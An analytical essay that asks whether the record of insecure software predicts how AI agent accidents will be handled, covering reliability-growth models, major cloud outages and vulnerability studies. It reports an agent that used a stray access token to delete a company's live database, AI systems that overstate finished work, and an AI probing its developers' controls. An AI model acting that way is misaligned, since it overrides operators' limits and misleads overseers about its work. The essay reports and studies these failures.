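# Software insecurity, software reliability and accidents by AI agents

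## The argument from software insecurity and the terms it uses

The argument from software insecurity concerns AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out. It argues that expensive accidents will not lead companies to build safe agents, because decades of expensive breaches have not led them to build secure software. Critics answer that break-ins are the wrong comparison, because most agent accidents involve no attacker. Software failures that also involve no attacker, such as crashes and miscalculations, have a history separate from that of break-ins.

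The proponents are arguing against the hope that small accidents will come first and that developers will learn from them in time. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an online essay, quotes a version of that hope from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding terms to an AI's objective (the quantity its training maximizes) to prevent unforeseen bad behavior. The essay replies that LeCun describes fixing a system quickly after trouble appears, which is different from building a system without the flaw. Quick fixes may be enough against accidents, but they are much less reassuring if someone is searching for the flaws that remain.

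### AI agents and recklessness

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works. At each step, the model either replies in text or chooses a tool to call and the inputs to give it. The tool might be a command line, a mailbox or a booking system. The tool's output then joins the text the model reads before the next step. Some agents have only a few tools. An airline's agent, for example, may only be able to look up tickets and issue refunds. Others can run any command on a computer. CERIAS (2026), the information security center at Purdue University, regards such agents as a new kind of software because they sit inside an organization's defenses and can create, change and delete files with no human involved.

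An agent is reckless if it does harm in pursuit of a task somebody gave it, without any plan to gain power. The word describes only the agent's conduct, not any mental state it may have. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that an agent working for the startup PocketOS ran into a mismatched credential during a routine job in a test environment and tried to fix the problem. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* recounts that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, along with the backups on the same volume.

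An AI that planned to gain power might hide its aims and probe its developers' controls for gaps. It would then be an attacker itself, so the comparison with break-ins would fit it far better than it fits the PocketOS agent.

### The argument and the objection

In premise form the argument is short:

1. Breaches of computer systems have been frequent and costly for decades.
2. Software is still insecure.
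3. So frequent, costly failures do not by themselves make an industry fix a problem.
4. So small failures by AI agents will not prevent catastrophic ones.

The evidence for 1 goes back decades. The first Computer Emergency Response Team was set up at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, the team started with four part-time workers, some of whom had no security background. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) reports that attacks on encrypted satellite television had cost that industry hundreds of millions of pounds by the mid-1990s.

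Few people dispute Premise 2. In February 2026, Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* reported that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws that had gone undetected for decades. New code has not been reliably better. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) describes the programs that people have AI write on demand as generally full of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can use.

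Because 3 includes the words "by themselves", a proponent can grant that laws or lawsuits would make companies fix their software, and claim only that being breached has not been enough. Versions of the argument differ in how much they conclude from the history. *What can we learn from insecure domains?* treats the poor state of cybersecurity as a precedent for AI agents, which it calls "insecure by design". *Security Mindset*, a post by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, draws the milder lesson that "security doesn't happen by accident", and that a system will lack any protection its designers did not deliberately put in. This could be true even if designers do learn from accidents, so it gives 4 less support than it may seem to.

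The objection also has four steps, numbered here from 5 to keep the two apart:

5. The record of insecure software is a record of failure under attack.
6. Most accidents by AI agents have no attacker.
7. Failures without an attacker resemble ordinary bugs, and developers have a separate record with ordinary bugs.
8. So the record of software reliability is a better guide to agent accidents than the record of breaches.

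On 6, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents that did real-world harm.

Someone who raises this objection accepts 1 and 2. They can also accept 3 if it means only that costly failures sometimes go unfixed, since one persistent example would establish that. But 4 needs a stronger version of 3 that covers accidents as well as attacks, and the evidence in 1 and 2 comes entirely from attacks. The objector therefore rejects the step from 3 to 4, because the cost of accidents could still lead people to fix what causes them, even though cost has not had that effect on failures under attack.

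The dispute is over which reference class to use for agent accidents. A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one, and agent accidents belong to several. They are costly software failures, like breaches, and they are also software failures that no attacker causes, like crashes and lost files. Both groupings are accurate, but the better one for prediction is the one whose members resemble agent accidents in whatever determines whether a problem gets fixed.

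Quintin Pope makes a similar argument about a related question in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security, and that people do not raise children with a security expert's suspicion either. Pope's main reason is that an AI system in training does not face adversaries to the extent that a computer network does. This applies only partly to deployed agents, which may well have hostile users.

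Even if the objection succeeds, 4 could still be true. The step from 3 to 4 also moves from small failures to catastrophic ones, which the objection doesn't address. There are also other arguments for 4, including one from the blog Cold Takes that doesn't depend on the history of software security. Cold Takes grants that companies test their systems and react to early problems, but still expects this to fall short because it is hard to measure whether an AI system is safe and companies have strong incentives to deploy quickly.

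### Attackers and accidents

An attacker, or adversary, is a person or system that looks for ways to make another system fail. An accidental failure is one that nobody intended or provoked. Security is how well a system withstands attackers, and reliability is how often it does what it should in ordinary use.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use a simple example to show why reliability and security need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message m over a line that may garble it. To let Bob detect errors, she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, m′, and checks that CRC(m′) equals S. Random errors are very unlikely to go undetected. If noise scrambles a message completely, a 32-bit checksum will match by chance about once in four billion times.

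If Eve controls the line, she can replace the message, compute the replacement's checksum with the same public formula, and send both to Bob, whose check will always pass. To guard against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a key k that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the message, but she cannot compute the matching code.

The checksum example illustrates the objection. The checksum is an excellent defense against noise but no defense against Eve, so its failures against Eve don't indicate how well it will work against noise. The authentication code catches random noise as well as tampering, so work on security can also improve reliability, though the reverse may not hold.

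Anderson and Needham called the two settings programming Murphy's computer and programming Satan's computer. The first means coping with things that go wrong by chance, and the second means coping with a hostile opponent who controls the network, so that its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They were writing about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges computers use to identify each other. Although a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, one published protocol contained a serious flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had helped to design, had one that lasted seventeen.

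The simplest case comes from one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check PINs while the mainframes were busy at night. The system was reliable for honest customers, but it was insecure because nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal used a card-encoding machine to put someone else's account number on his own card, then typed his own PIN and took money from that person's account.

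The same flaw may lead to a failure with or without an attacker. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 require approval. An agent can break that rule because a fraudster tricked it or because it made a mistake. Whether the rule is a matter of security or safety depends only on the source of the risk. A count of accidents that involved no attacker therefore shows how agents have failed so far, but it does not show that they lack flaws attackers could exploit.

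### Reliability and safety

Safety is freedom from serious harm, whether from accidents or attacks. Lin and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean avoiding unintended harm, and treat deliberate attacks as a matter of security.

The objection uses a record of reliability to predict whether agents will become safe, but reliability and safety are different properties that are easily confused. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thickening the walls of a tank that holds flammable gas under pressure makes the tank more reliable, because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure inside may be much higher and the explosion more violent. If thicker walls made bursts a tenth as frequent but thirty times as destructive, the expected damage would triple. A relief valve lets gas out before the pressure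 becomes dangerous, so even a thin-walled tank can be safe with one.

The chapter also lists ways accidents happen even when every part works as specified: the parts interact in ways nobody anticipated, somebody made a wrong assumption, or people run the system outside the conditions it was built for. Conversely, engineers can build safe systems out of unreliable parts, and the chapter recommends treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable part.

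Even if efforts to make AI agents more reliable succeed completely, the worst accidents may not become less likely. If a model makes so few mistakes that companies trust it with more access, the mistakes that remain can do more damage. A limit outside the model can reduce that damage, such as a database rule that blocks the deletion of live data until a person confirms it.

### What decides whether the analogy holds

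Three questions settle how much of the breach record carries over to agent accidents.

Whether the history of software insecurity applies to accidents depends on why software stays insecure. One explanation is that attackers keep searching for new flaws, in which case the history does not apply to accidents that involve no attacker. Another is that the companies that could fix the software do not bear the losses. The same may be true of accidents, in which case the absence of an attacker is much less reassuring.

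Customers cannot demand a fix for a failure they never learn about. The loss of PocketOS's database was obvious, but other failures are harder to notice. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* reports on "invisible errors", mistakes plausible enough to escape notice that compound as an agent works through a long task. The phrase comes from a founder of a company that sells a remedy, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar experiences with AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not.

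Repairs are more likely to last against ordinary users, who do not change their habits to get around a bug fix, than against an attacker, who will look for another flaw. Agents complicate this because the same model works in thousands of different environments. PocketOS can remove the stray token from its files, but that does not remove tokens from other companies' files or make the model less ready to use them.

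## How ordinary software becomes reliable, and how far it has

Many large programs contain thousands of bugs when they go into service, yet people rely on them every day. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) cites crude estimates of one to ten errors per thousand lines of professionally written code, or 1,000 to 10,000 in a program of a million lines. Programs kept growing, although twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect that so many errors would keep them small. Some researchers had hoped to eliminate the errors by proving mathematically that code was correct, but programmers mostly did without the proofs. By 1996, the software in telephone exchanges ran to tens of millions of lines and received thousands of updates a year, and telephone service had become much more reliable.

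### The repair loop

Much of this reliability comes from repair. A user triggers a bug, somebody notices the failure, a programmer finds the cause, the developer ships a fix, and the bug does not come back. As fixes accumulate, the failure rate falls, which engineers call reliability growth.

The security company CrowdStrike went through all of these steps in July 2024, after one of its updates crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). Its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack, runs partly inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the sensor small files of detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a sensor version released in February 2024 introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplying data to these rules provided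 only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepted any value, and the sensor never tried to read the missing one. The company's 12 automated test cases had the same wildcard. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the 21st value, the sensors tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Nobody could overlook this failure, and the memory records that Windows saved as it crashed pointed to the faulty instruction. Within eight days, CrowdStrike's build tools were checking the number of fields in every rule type, and the company had confirmed that no other type had the same mismatch. It also stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list, wrote tests that try a specific value in each field, and began sending new rules to a few machines before the rest. By July 29, about 99% of the sensors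 were back online. The company says this failure can no longer recur, which is believable given the repairs it describes.

The loop works well only if people keep using the program in roughly the same way, so that fixing past failures prevents future ones. Engineers call this usage pattern the operational profile. Failures also have to be visible, programmers have to be able to trace them to a cause, and the fixes have to remove more bugs than they add.

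Wrong assumptions about how software will be used can be deadly, as a failure in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War shows. A Patriot missile battery did not intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, recounts that the Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to keep the computer running that long.

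Fixes can be slow to arrive even for known bugs. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites E. N. Adams's finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Developers have to pay to test and release a fix, and customers may reasonably put off installing it in case it breaks something else.

Fixes can also bring old bugs back. Bugs tend to occur where code is obscure or complicated, and Hoare warns that any later change to such code is likely to reintroduce them. Developers usually guard against this with regression tests, which run each new version of a program through many checks, including every one that has caught a bug before. If the new version fails, developers keep using the old one until someone fixes the new one.

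### How fast the failure rate falls

Suppose a bug causes failures at random, on average once every M hours of use, and the developer fixes it permanently as soon as it causes one. The probability that the bug is still there after t hours of use is exp(−t/M). A bug with M = 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of remaining after 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 22,000 of remaining after 10,000 hours.

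While it survives, each bug adds 1/M to the program's failure rate. The expected failure rate after t hours is therefore the sum, over all the bugs the program started with, of

(1/M) × exp(−t/M).

For example, take a program with 10 bugs that have M = 1,000 hours, 100 bugs with M = 10,000 and 1,000 bugs with M = 100,000. At the start, each of the three groups causes one failure per 100 hours, so the program fails about once every 33 hours. With perfect repair, it improves as follows:

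| Hours of use | Average time between failures | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 hours | 1,110 |
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 1,084 |
| 10,000 | 79 hours | 942 |
| 100,000 | 272 hours | 368 |

After 100,000 hours, the program fails about an eighth as often as it did at first, though a third of its bugs remain. The 110 most active bugs made up a tenth of the total but caused two thirds of the early failures, and all of them are almost certainly gone. Each of the 368 remaining bugs causes a failure about once in 100,000 hours, so a given user may never encounter a particular one, but an attacker could search for them.

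The hours in the table are totals across all users. A hundred copies running day and night reach 100,000 hours in six weeks, so a popular program can move through the whole table quickly if its users report failures and install the fixes.

In the standard model, the failure rate of a large program after t hours of use is roughly K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. By then, bugs whose mean time to cause a failure, M, is far below t are mostly gone, and those with M far above t have hardly begun to cause failures. Most failures therefore come from bugs with M close to t, each of which adds roughly 1/t to the failure rate. If there are about as many bugs with M between 1,000 and 10,000 hours as between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on up the scale, the total is proportional to 1/t. Anderson argues that large programs come to have roughly this mix after long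 testing. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth then takes ten times as much use.

The program in the table improves more slowly than this because each rarer group has ten times as many bugs as the one before. Its failure rate falls about sixfold between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of use, where K/t would give a hundredfold fall. But its expected failure rate has an upper limit. After t hours, a bug's expected contribution to the failure rate is greatest if its M equals t, when it is 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. A program that began with N bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e × t). For 1,110 bugs and 100,000 hours, that is one failure every 245 hours, so the example is close to the worst case. Anderson credits Bishop and Bloomfield with the first proof of a worst-case bound like this, in 1996.

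Engineers had a rule of thumb to the same effect before the theory existed. A large, complex system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to run 100,000 hours between failures. This makes it hard to rule out very rare failures in advance. Anderson traces the rule to Adams's work on IBM's mainframes and reports that many later studies have confirmed it.

The model assumes that a program has many independent bugs, that users find them at random, and that the developer fixes each one immediately. The assumption of random discovery is probably the most misleading in practice, because hours of use are evidence of reliability only if they resemble later use. Anderson notes that a tester can run a program until it seems very reliable, and a second tester can then quickly find several new bugs. CrowdStrike's sensor is a more extreme case. Customers had been running the faulty version for months,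 but every rule had a wildcard for the 21st field, so their use never tested that field.

The model also describes a program that changes only through bug fixes, but most commercial programs change in other ways too. Anderson expects new code to cause most of the failures in a program that keeps growing. Each round of new features may add roughly enough bugs to cancel the reliability gained from fixes since the last round. In that case reliability would level off, and a company that added features faster would have a less reliable product.

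### Early evidence

Adams's 1984 study fits the model's main prediction that a few active bugs cause most of the trouble. Adams treated each defect in IBM's code as causing problems at its own rate, and asked how much customers gained by installing fixes before the defects affected them. Most of the gain came from fixing a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which turned up early in the code's life. Once the code had been through some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to fix most of the remaining defects only if they caused a problem, since a fix could itself contain an error.

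Hoare explains the same pattern by comparing bugs to mosquitoes. Fixing the bugs that show up in tests works well on programs, although swatting the mosquitoes that bite you does nothing to reduce a swarm. It is as if there were two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a more numerous, gentle kind that hardly ever bites. People can swat the vicious ones and live comfortably with the rest.

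According to Hoare, this works because people use even the most general-purpose programs in very stereotyped ways. Normal testing and operation run less than a fifth of the code in a large system. When customers receive a new version, nearly all the errors appear when they first run their existing programs with it. After that, the rate of new error reports drops to a low, almost constant level.

An error found at that stage may be so rare that nobody would expect to see it again for 5,000 years. Hoare calculates that if customers find a hundred such errors a year, the code must contain about half a million of them, and a thousand years of fixing every error that appears would cut the error rate by only 20%. (The exponential formula gives 18%.) Hoare concludes that past a certain point, both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving such errors unreported and uncorrected.

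Hoare presents the two kinds of bug as a conjecture and asks whether anyone has observed them in practice. A smooth spread of failure rates, like the one in Anderson's model, would produce much the same pattern, and Adams's results can also be explained without a sharp division. Reports may also fall partly because customers adapt to the program, rather than only because it has fewer bugs. Hoare points out that customers who run into an error often find it easier to change their own code to avoid it than to report it.

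Hoare attributes software's reliability only partly to repair, and also credits design reviews, strict management and a good deal of over-engineering. Some telephone systems run audit programs that check the system's records for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. These audits have lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months, without anyone finding the bugs responsible. They suit a telephone exchange because hardly anyone notices an occasional lost record, but Hoare would not recommend them for air traffic control. All this work is also expensive, and programmers estimated that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors.

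Cook (2018) revisited Hoare's question two decades later in *Software quality* and found the situation much the same. Systems were far larger, but formal proof was still uncommon.

Few people had died from software errors by the time Hoare was writing. He cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who in 1994 published a count of deaths that could reliably be attributed to dependence on computers. MacKenzie counted several thousand, but software errors explained only ten or so, most of them from wrong doses in radiation treatment for cancer. The best-known radiation accidents involved a machine called the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

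The figure of ten or so cannot include the 28 soldiers killed by a missile at Dhahran, although Army investigators blamed a software error for the failure to stop it. Whether to count them depends on whether one attributes their deaths to the software or to the missile. Including them would roughly quadruple the total, so the exact number means little. Even then, software errors would account for only a small share of several thousand deaths. But MacKenzie's count measures safety more than reliability, since many programs can fail often without killing anyone.

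### Recent outages

Software is now reliable enough for banks, shops and governments to depend on it all day, but large accidental outages keep happening. The longest-running figures come from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centers. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 50% of data center operators surveyed in 2025 had an outage with a real impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. The share fell every year, though only from 55% to 50% over the last two. Serious and severe outages made up about a tenth of the total in both 2024 and 2025.

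These results are encouraging for data centers, but they are weaker evidence about software. Power problems were the main cause of 45% of the operators' most recent outages, so better electrical equipment could account for much of the improvement. Each survey also covers the previous three years, so successive surveys overlap.

In a separate question, the institute asked 74 respondents to name up to three common causes of major outages that began in their computer systems or software. The most common answers were software or firmware faults (53%) and mistakes in configuring or changing a system (51%). Only 15% named a cyberattack or other security issue. Millward (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* that Splunk, which sells monitoring and security software, found in a survey that about 30% of all downtime events were security-related. The surveys count different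 things, but in both of them most outages have causes other than security issues.

Attacks may cause longer outages, however. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages from 2025 in their highest severity category. Software or configuration errors caused four of them, at Barclays, Microsoft, Amazon and the internet company Cloudflare. Fires caused two, and a cooling failure caused one. The other three were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment. Marks & Spencer could not sell online for 46 days after its attack, and Jaguar's systems were down for five weeks, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion. The software failure at Barclays lasted days, and the one at Amazon lasted less than a day. Ten cases from public reports can't establish a rule, but Donnellan and colleagues also link attacks to long recoveries, because victims lose their data or access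 to it.

#### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs a database called DynamoDB that many of its other services need. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like an address book for the internet. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that keeps these addresses up to date. One component draws up new lists of addresses, and three independent copies of another component install them, so that the system can survive the loss of one copy.

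Each copy checks once, before it begins to install a list, that the list is newer than the one in place. On the night of October 19, one copy ran unusually slowly. While it was working, another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new list with its old one, and the faster copy then deleted that old list as part of its clean-up. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, in a state the software could not repair.

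The failure started at 11:48 p.m. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption went on for almost another 12 hours. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, which took so long that the attempts timed out and more attempts joined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so engineers had to work one out during the outage.

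After the outage, AWS turned off the address software worldwide until it could fix the bug. It also promised new tests of the recovery process and limits on how much work can pile up. The tests and limits go well beyond the original bug, which suggests that a large outage can lead a company to fix weaknesses that had not yet caused an outage on their own.

#### Microsoft, November 2026

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than to cyberattacks. One of the largest hit Microsoft on November 12 and disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services. Microsoft traced it to a bug in a software change that it began to introduce in July, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). The bug ran worldwide for more than three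 months without causing trouble, until heavier traffic coincided with reduced server capacity. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft found no evidence of an attack.

Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and equipment from that in live use. The fault was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, but the tests had focused on less powerful ones. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) calls the bug "previously-encountered". If that means Microsoft had already seen the bug, its process for fixing bugs had already failed before November.

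### Why large outages recur

The bugs behind the CrowdStrike, Amazon and Microsoft failures all went unnoticed in working systems until unusual circumstances triggered them. The repair loop is poorly suited to preventing such failures, because it usually starts only after a bug has caused one. When a bug first caused a failure on an IBM mainframe in 1984, it usually affected one customer, and the others could install the fix before it happened to them. CrowdStrike's customers all received the same faulty file with no staged rollout, so the first failure hit millions of machines. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail at once because they share a component.

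Sending an update to a few machines first keeps the first failure small. This would very likely have worked for CrowdStrike, whose faulty rule crashed machines soon after it arrived. It would not have been enough for Microsoft, whose change had been running everywhere for months before a particular combination of traffic and server capacity triggered the bug. Tests under more realistic loads might have found that bug, and a limit on how many servers can fail together might have contained the failure.

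The trend in large outages is less clear. AWS's public list of reports on its biggest failures has eight entries from 2011 to 2015, five from 2016 to 2020 and five from 2021 to 2025. AWS grew enormously over that time, so a steady number of failures probably means fewer for each customer. But the list includes power and network failures as well as software bugs, and AWS promises to keep each report available for only five years, so some older ones may be missing.

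The Uptime Institute recorded 118 publicly reported outages in 2020 and 122 in 2025, but it warns that these numbers depend on what the press and social media cover, and it has stopped collecting the smallest cases. The cost of each outage seems to be rising. One in five operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $1 million, and in Splunk's survey, downtime costs at 2,000 of the world's largest companies had risen by 50% in two years. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the rise partly to more businesses depending on the same data centers.

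A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the hours of use, and neither AWS's list nor Uptime's analysis gives those hours. Their figures therefore cannot show whether an hour of computing is more or less likely to end in a failure now than in 2011.

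## How an attacker changes the odds of failure

Ordinary users run into a program's bugs by chance. An attacker can pick a bug that hardly anyone would trigger by accident and trigger it on purpose, repeatedly. A flaw that causes one accidental failure in a billion hours barely affects a program's reliability, but an attacker who knows about it may be able to use it to break into thousands of computers in a day.

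Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reports a common belief that vulnerabilities are harder to find than ordinary bugs. Ordinary bugs often cause obvious failures in normal use, but many vulnerabilities are probably flaws that users rarely trigger by accident, so somebody has to find them by inspecting the code. The repairs that make software reliable start when a user notices a failure, which may never happen with these flaws.

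Attackers also respond to fixes by looking for another way in, and a fix can show them how to break into computers that do not have it yet.

### A million rare bugs

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) quantifies the attacker's advantage using a hypothetical large program with 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000,000,000 hours. Any one bug almost never appears, but together they make the program fail about once every 1,000 hours.

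Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that runs the program. He has a day job, so he can test it for only 1,000 hours a year, in which he can expect to find one bug. Brian's job is to find Paddy's bug first. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and reports from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. After H hours of testing, the chance that Brian has found that particular bug is

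1 − exp(−H/1,000,000,000),

which is close to H/1,000,000,000 as long as H is far below a billion. For 10,000,000 hours it comes to 1%. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and finds about 10,000 bugs, but 99 times out of 100 Paddy's bug is not among them.

Anderson's paper instead has Brian finding 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. Those figures would be right for 100,000,000 hours of testing, ten times the number the paper states. Correcting them strengthens Anderson's conclusion. Anderson also expects Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years, but at the stated pace Brian would have a 10% chance by then and would need 69 years to reach a 50% chance.

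Paddy doesn't need to be a good tester, because an ordinary user who ran the program for 1,000 hours would also expect to encounter one bug. The user might lose some work and never see that bug again, but Paddy can note what triggered it and exploit it whenever he wants.

Anderson considers whether it helps Brian that most bugs are useless to an attacker. If only 1% of bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find one he can use. He could get those hours from 100 volunteers, or trade information with other attackers. 100,000 hours is still only a hundredth of Brian's yearly effort, and the chance that Brian has found the same bug is still 1%.

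Brian would do better with a single change that removes many bugs. At the time, many vulnerabilities were stack overflows, in which a program writes more data into a part of memory than it can hold. A new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, might eliminate all of them. If stack overflows made up half of the bugs Paddy could use, his search would take twice as long. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers could find all its bugs, but Anderson doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience to developers.

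### Tools that help both sides

In a later paper, Anderson concluded that, under the standard assumptions about reliability growth, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally.

After t hours of testing and repair, a large program's failure rate is roughly K/t. Suppose the developer keeps the source code secret, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers then find flaws at 1/λ of the rate they would have managed with the code. But if the defenders also had to test without the code, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours with it, so they left more bugs for the attackers to find. The two effects cancel:

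(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

With λ = 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing without the code are equivalent to 2,000 hours with it. The program is then five times as likely to fail a given test, but attackers also test at a fifth of the speed, so the two effects cancel out. The same reasoning applies to a tool that makes bugs easier to find. Even with equal help, Paddy has a better chance than Brian because he can use any bug, while Brian has to find the one Paddy chose.

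The result depends on the reliability model's assumptions that bugs are independent, found at random and repaired immediately. Anderson expected all three to fail in practice. Most network attacks at the time used flaws for which a patch already existed. Attackers did not need to search for new flaws because they could attack customers who had not installed the patch.

Bugs can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years without a known attack, mostly because few people outside the industry had looked at them closely. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, which left the technology largely ineffective.

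Attackers search for flaws deliberately, and hostile testers often find flaws that evaluators paid by the developer miss. For example, in the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.

Anderson's comparison of Windows and Linux suggests that ordinary use does little to improve security. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If their hours of use had counted as security testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as secure, but people were reporting about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each. Anderson attributed this to differences in the original code and in how well people tested it. Another possible explanation is that most ordinary use never comes near a vulnerability.

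### Do vulnerabilities run out?

If a program had few vulnerabilities, defenders could eventually remove nearly all of them, and new discoveries would become rare. Rescorla looked for such a decline in the May 2003 edition of a US government index of vulnerabilities. The analysis followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 from their release. Each had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. The rate of discovery showed no statistically significant fall in any of them. The fitted line sloped downward for three of the four, but by so little that chance could explain it.

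Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in a released program. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities produced a downward curve, but Rescorla warned that this method exaggerates the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old flaws. Even so, Rescorla estimated that half the vulnerabilities would be found in about 2.5 years in one part of the paper and 3.5 in another, while the fitted exponential curve implies 2.8. Serious vulnerabilities seemed to last slightly longer than the rest.

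The data suggested that discovery might stay constant, but were too sparse to show that it does. The dates when each flaw first appeared were also unreliable. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter sought better data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported from May 1998 to November 2005 and searched old versions of the code by hand to find where each one began. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied.

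Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. In a reliability growth model fitted to the data, the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. By the model's estimate, people had found about two thirds of the original flaws, which would leave roughly 40. Half of the flaws that people found went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years.

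Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox browser data. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code. The best evidence therefore suggests that vulnerabilities run out, but slowly, and that new code adds more.

### Measuring effort instead of time

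A fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people searched OpenBSD, how long they spent or how skilled they were, and Rescorla had the same problem. The encryption library OpenSSL had a misleadingly low count of known flaws, which rose because the project began to take security more seriously. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), its developers tripled their monthly code changes after a security crisis and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

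Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, had proposed a way around this. Engineers express reliability as the probability that a system runs for a given time without failing. For deliberate attacks, Littlewood and colleagues replace time with the attacker's effort. If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next break-in, the system's security is

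R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that it withstands an attack of effort e. Effort can include money, skill and hours spent practicing on another copy of the system. A bribe may take no time at all, but a larger one is more likely to work. A system that nobody attacks can run forever without a break-in, so its years of safe operation say little about R(e).

Attackers also learn from their failures. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses passwords without repeating any. If m of n possible passwords have failed, the next guess has a 1/(n − m) chance of being right. With 10,000 possible passwords, that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 on the first guess to 1 in 1,000 after 9,000 failures. The attacker could also sell the list of wrong guesses. In the simplest model of accidental failure, by contrast, a program that has run for 9,000 hours without trouble is no more likely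 to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

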